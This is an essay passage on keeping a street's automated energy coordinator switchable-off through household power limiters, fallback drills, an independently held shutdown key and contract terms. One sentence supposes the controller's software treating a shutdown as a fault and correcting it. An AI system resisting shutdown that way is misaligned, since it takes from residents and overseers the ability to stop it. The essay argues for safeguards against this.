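The right to switch off a coordinator is credible only if people could live with the result. On the street, each home therefore needs a simple limiter that caps its power at a fixed level when the controller stops. The association also has to keep the number of homes low enough for that cap to be bearable. If it wants to keep 3 kW as the fallback, it cannot connect the extra 20 homes. The families waiting for a connection would then bear part of the burden of keeping the residents free to leave, so the residents should have to decide openly whether that freedom is worth it.

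Somebody must also know how to run the fallback. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, after years without them, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The street could similarly run on its fixed limit for a few evenings each year, including a cold one. Residents would find out what life without the controller is like, and engineers would find out whether the limiters still work. If the fallback had a one-in-five chance of failing each time, four such evenings would reveal the fault with a probability of

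1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59,

which is a good reason to hold more than four in the first year.

The shutdown switch should be outside the controller's reach, and someone who doesn't work for the controller's operator should hold the key. Otherwise the operator could delay or refuse a shutdown, or the software could treat it as a fault and correct it. The contract needs to set the exit fee in advance, rule out automatic renewal and require the association's agreement to any changes. It also has to cover copies of the data, because League City's bags didn't affect records that other agencies already held.

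Some coordinators may be so useful that there is no tolerable way to do without them. A national grid that relied on one to balance millions of batteries and heaters might take years to redesign. The public could still replace the operator, change the system's goals or tighten the limits on what it may do. A second system, built and run by someone else, would make those threats more credible. But before voters approve such a coordinator, they should be told that they may never be able to go back to living without one.
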